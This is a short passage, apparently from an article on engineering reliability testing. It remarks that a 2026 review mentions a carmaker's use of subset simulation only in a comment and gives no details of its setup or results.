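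Published studies may therefore underestimate how much developers automate. The 2026 review mentions the carmaker's use of methods like subset simulation only in a comment on another group's paper. The review doesn't describe how the engineers set up those methods, what failure rates they found or whether a result ever delayed a release.
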